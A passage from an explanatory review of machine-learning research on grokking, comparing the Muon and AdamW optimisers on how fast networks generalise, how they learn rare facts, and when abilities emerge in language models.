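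The learning rate seems to affect the time to generalise largely through the size of the weights. A tenfold range of learning rates changed that time by a factor of seven when Truong and colleagues let the weights change freely, but by a factor of only about two when they held the size of the weights fixed.

Weight size can't explain every case of grokking. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) found grokking in a network trained on modular addition without weight decay, while the weights were growing. Truong and colleagues found that their result changed when they added layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales the values passing through the network, so it is risky to apply the formula to language models.

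Unequal training settings can make an architecture look better than it is. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Truong et al., 2026) compared transformers with simpler networks on modular addition and found that their grokking delays differed by a factor of only 1.11 once the training settings matched.

### Muon and AdamW on grokking

AdamW adjusts the update to each weight separately, according to the size of that weight's recent updates. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as one matrix. It splits the matrix's update into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, a step called orthogonalisation. If an update has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon changes both to 1. In practice, AdamW still updates some parts of a network trained with Muon, such as the weights that convert tokens into internal values.

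*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) reported that small transformers generalised after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. These averages combine several arithmetic tasks and a parity task, so Muon could have been slower on an individual task.

In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) found that Muon took 8,925 steps on average to grok modular subtraction and failed in one of five runs, while AdamW took 5,850 steps and never failed. Wang attributes the delay to a scaling factor in Muon, not to orthogonalisation. But Muon without that factor still took 6,230 steps, more than AdamW, so the factor can't be the whole explanation.

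On modular addition, the result depended on the learning rate and on what counted as success. For each setting, the table shows the average number of steps over four runs until accuracy on new examples first reached 95%, and until it stayed there.

| Learning rate | AdamW, first reached | Muon, first reached | AdamW, stayed | Muon, stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (three of four runs) | 5,481 | 7,633 | 5,481 |
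| 0.001 | 2,381 | 1,856 | 6,044 | 4,744 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 881 | 7,769 | 6,631 |

Increasing the learning rate tenfold made AdamW reach 95% eight times as fast, a much larger effect than switching to Muon at any one rate. But networks trained at the highest rate repeatedly lost and regained the ability, much like those in *Extrapolation by Association*.

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem. Networks generalised under all nine Muon settings tested, but later lost accuracy under every one. They generalised under seven of 11 AdamW settings and later lost accuracy under four of those seven. In the settings selected for comparison, networks took a median of 5,400 steps to generalise with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW. The comparison is unequal because the researchers chose AdamW's setting for stability as well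 as speed.

The two optimisers may also lead to different solutions. In Wang's experiments, networks trained with AdamW represented numbers using a few frequencies, like the network that Nanda and colleagues decoded, while networks trained with Muon used nearly all frequencies. Wang describes this measure of frequency use as coarse, and it doesn't establish that the networks used different algorithms. If they did, the optimiser would have determined which algorithm networks of the same size learned.

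### Learning rare facts

Muon's equal treatment of directions should help a network learn from rare examples. Suppose a network has to learn two unrelated facts, one of which appears 100 times as often as the other. The common fact's direction is then about 100 times as strong in the average error signal. Plain gradient descent therefore learns the common fact far faster, while Muon strengthens both at the same rate.

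*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. Models with 160 million parameters learned the facts about the frequent people almost perfectly with either Muon or Adam, but learned those about the rare people much better and faster with Muon. So how often a fact must appear before a model of a given size learns it depends partly on the optimiser.

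They also proved that, in a simplified one-layer memory, Muon learns all facts almost equally well, while Adam may or may not, depending on how the network represents them. The proof assumes that every fact has its own independent direction, so the memory's width must be at least the number of facts. It therefore explains how an optimiser can speed up the learning of rare facts when the memory is wide enough for all of them. It doesn't show that Muon would help in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, where narrow networks were not wide enough.

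### The evidence in language models

There is little evidence that changing the optimiser moves the point of a jump in language models. Most comparisons measure average loss or final test scores at one or a few sizes, not the size at which an ability appears. For example, in *IMU-1* (2026), replacing AdamW with a version of Muon cut a small model's training loss from 3.250 to 3.156 on the same amount of text. Some abilities might have appeared earlier as a result, but the loss figures can't show whether they did.

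There is also reason to doubt that Muon's lower loss comes from learning attention patterns faster. In a model with 160 million parameters trained on web text, Wang and colleagues found that Muon reduced the loss from 3.92 to 3.57. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the weights that carry information through the attention heads gave 94% of that improvement, while using it only for the weights that determine where heads attend gave 9%. If an ability depends on the model first learning the right attention pattern, as in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, Muon may help it less than the drop in loss suggests. However, an ability that the text rarely requires could improve greatly with almost no effect on average loss.

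Fine-tuning results are mixed. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon, once pretraining had used enough data. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at a lower ratio of training tokens to parameters, so a comparison of optimisers at one model size may not hold at another. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that using more Muon updates during fine-tuning generally improved the test scores of models with 1.2 billion parameters, whichever optimiser had pretrained them.

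Poor tuning could produce some of these differences. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best learning rate for Muon was about a third of the best rate for AdamW, and loss rose quickly at higher rates. When each optimiser used its own best rate, the loss curves were almost identical. A researcher who used AdamW's rate for both would have wrongly concluded that Muon was worse.

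A preliminary experiment by Baherwani and colleagues gives more direct evidence that training methods can change when an ability appears. They trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences, either nested brackets or cellular automata, and then on ten billion tokens of web text. On average over four seeds, these models learned to complete a repeated two-token word earlier than models trained only on web text, even counting the extra artificial tokens. The artificial sequences did not consistently help with continuing a numbered list. With one seed, the model that started with cellular automata learned the John and Mary task, while the one trained only on web text did not. The researchers warn that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions.

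Optimisers also complicate comparisons between published models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon. If one of these has an ability that an older, smaller model trained with AdamW lacks, the optimiser is one of several possible reasons.

### Separating three effects of size

A larger model may succeed because it has more places in which a solution can form, because it learns more from each example, or because it trained for longer or with better settings. A simple calculation shows why a plot against model size can't separate these. Suppose a model has h heads, each with a small chance r of finding the right pattern at any step, and trains for t steps. Its chance of success is:

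1 − e^(−h·r·t)

If h·r·t is 0.1, the model succeeds about 10% of the time. Multiplying any one of the three by 30 raises the chance to 95%. The formula is too simple for real networks, which make hidden progress instead of searching at random, but all three effects can produce the same curve, and they tend to change together.

Dividing a fixed width among different numbers of heads is the best test so far of whether having more heads to search makes a difference, because it holds the parameters, data and number of steps constant. But it also changes the size of each head, so the linear-map result, where even heads of dimension 1 worked well, is easier to interpret than the cellular-automaton result.

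A researcher can isolate learning speed by changing the optimiser while keeping the network and data the same, as Wang did. Each optimiser needs its own range of learning rates, because one badly chosen rate can affect the result more than the choice of optimiser does. Training length also matters, since in the experiments that held weight size fixed, networks that seemed to have failed later succeeded when given enough time.

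The attention control could help show why larger models do better. When Baherwani and colleagues used it with inputs of different lengths, the plateaus no longer differed in length. Repeating it with models of different sizes would show whether larger models still learn faster when none of them has to find the attention pattern. If they did, they would have some advantage besides finding the pattern.

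For language models, the equivalent test would train several sizes with several seeds, tune the learning rate for each size and optimiser, and continue training the smaller models well past the usual stopping point. It would record how often models of each size learned a particular ability, and after how much training text. None of the optimiser comparisons described here does all of this.
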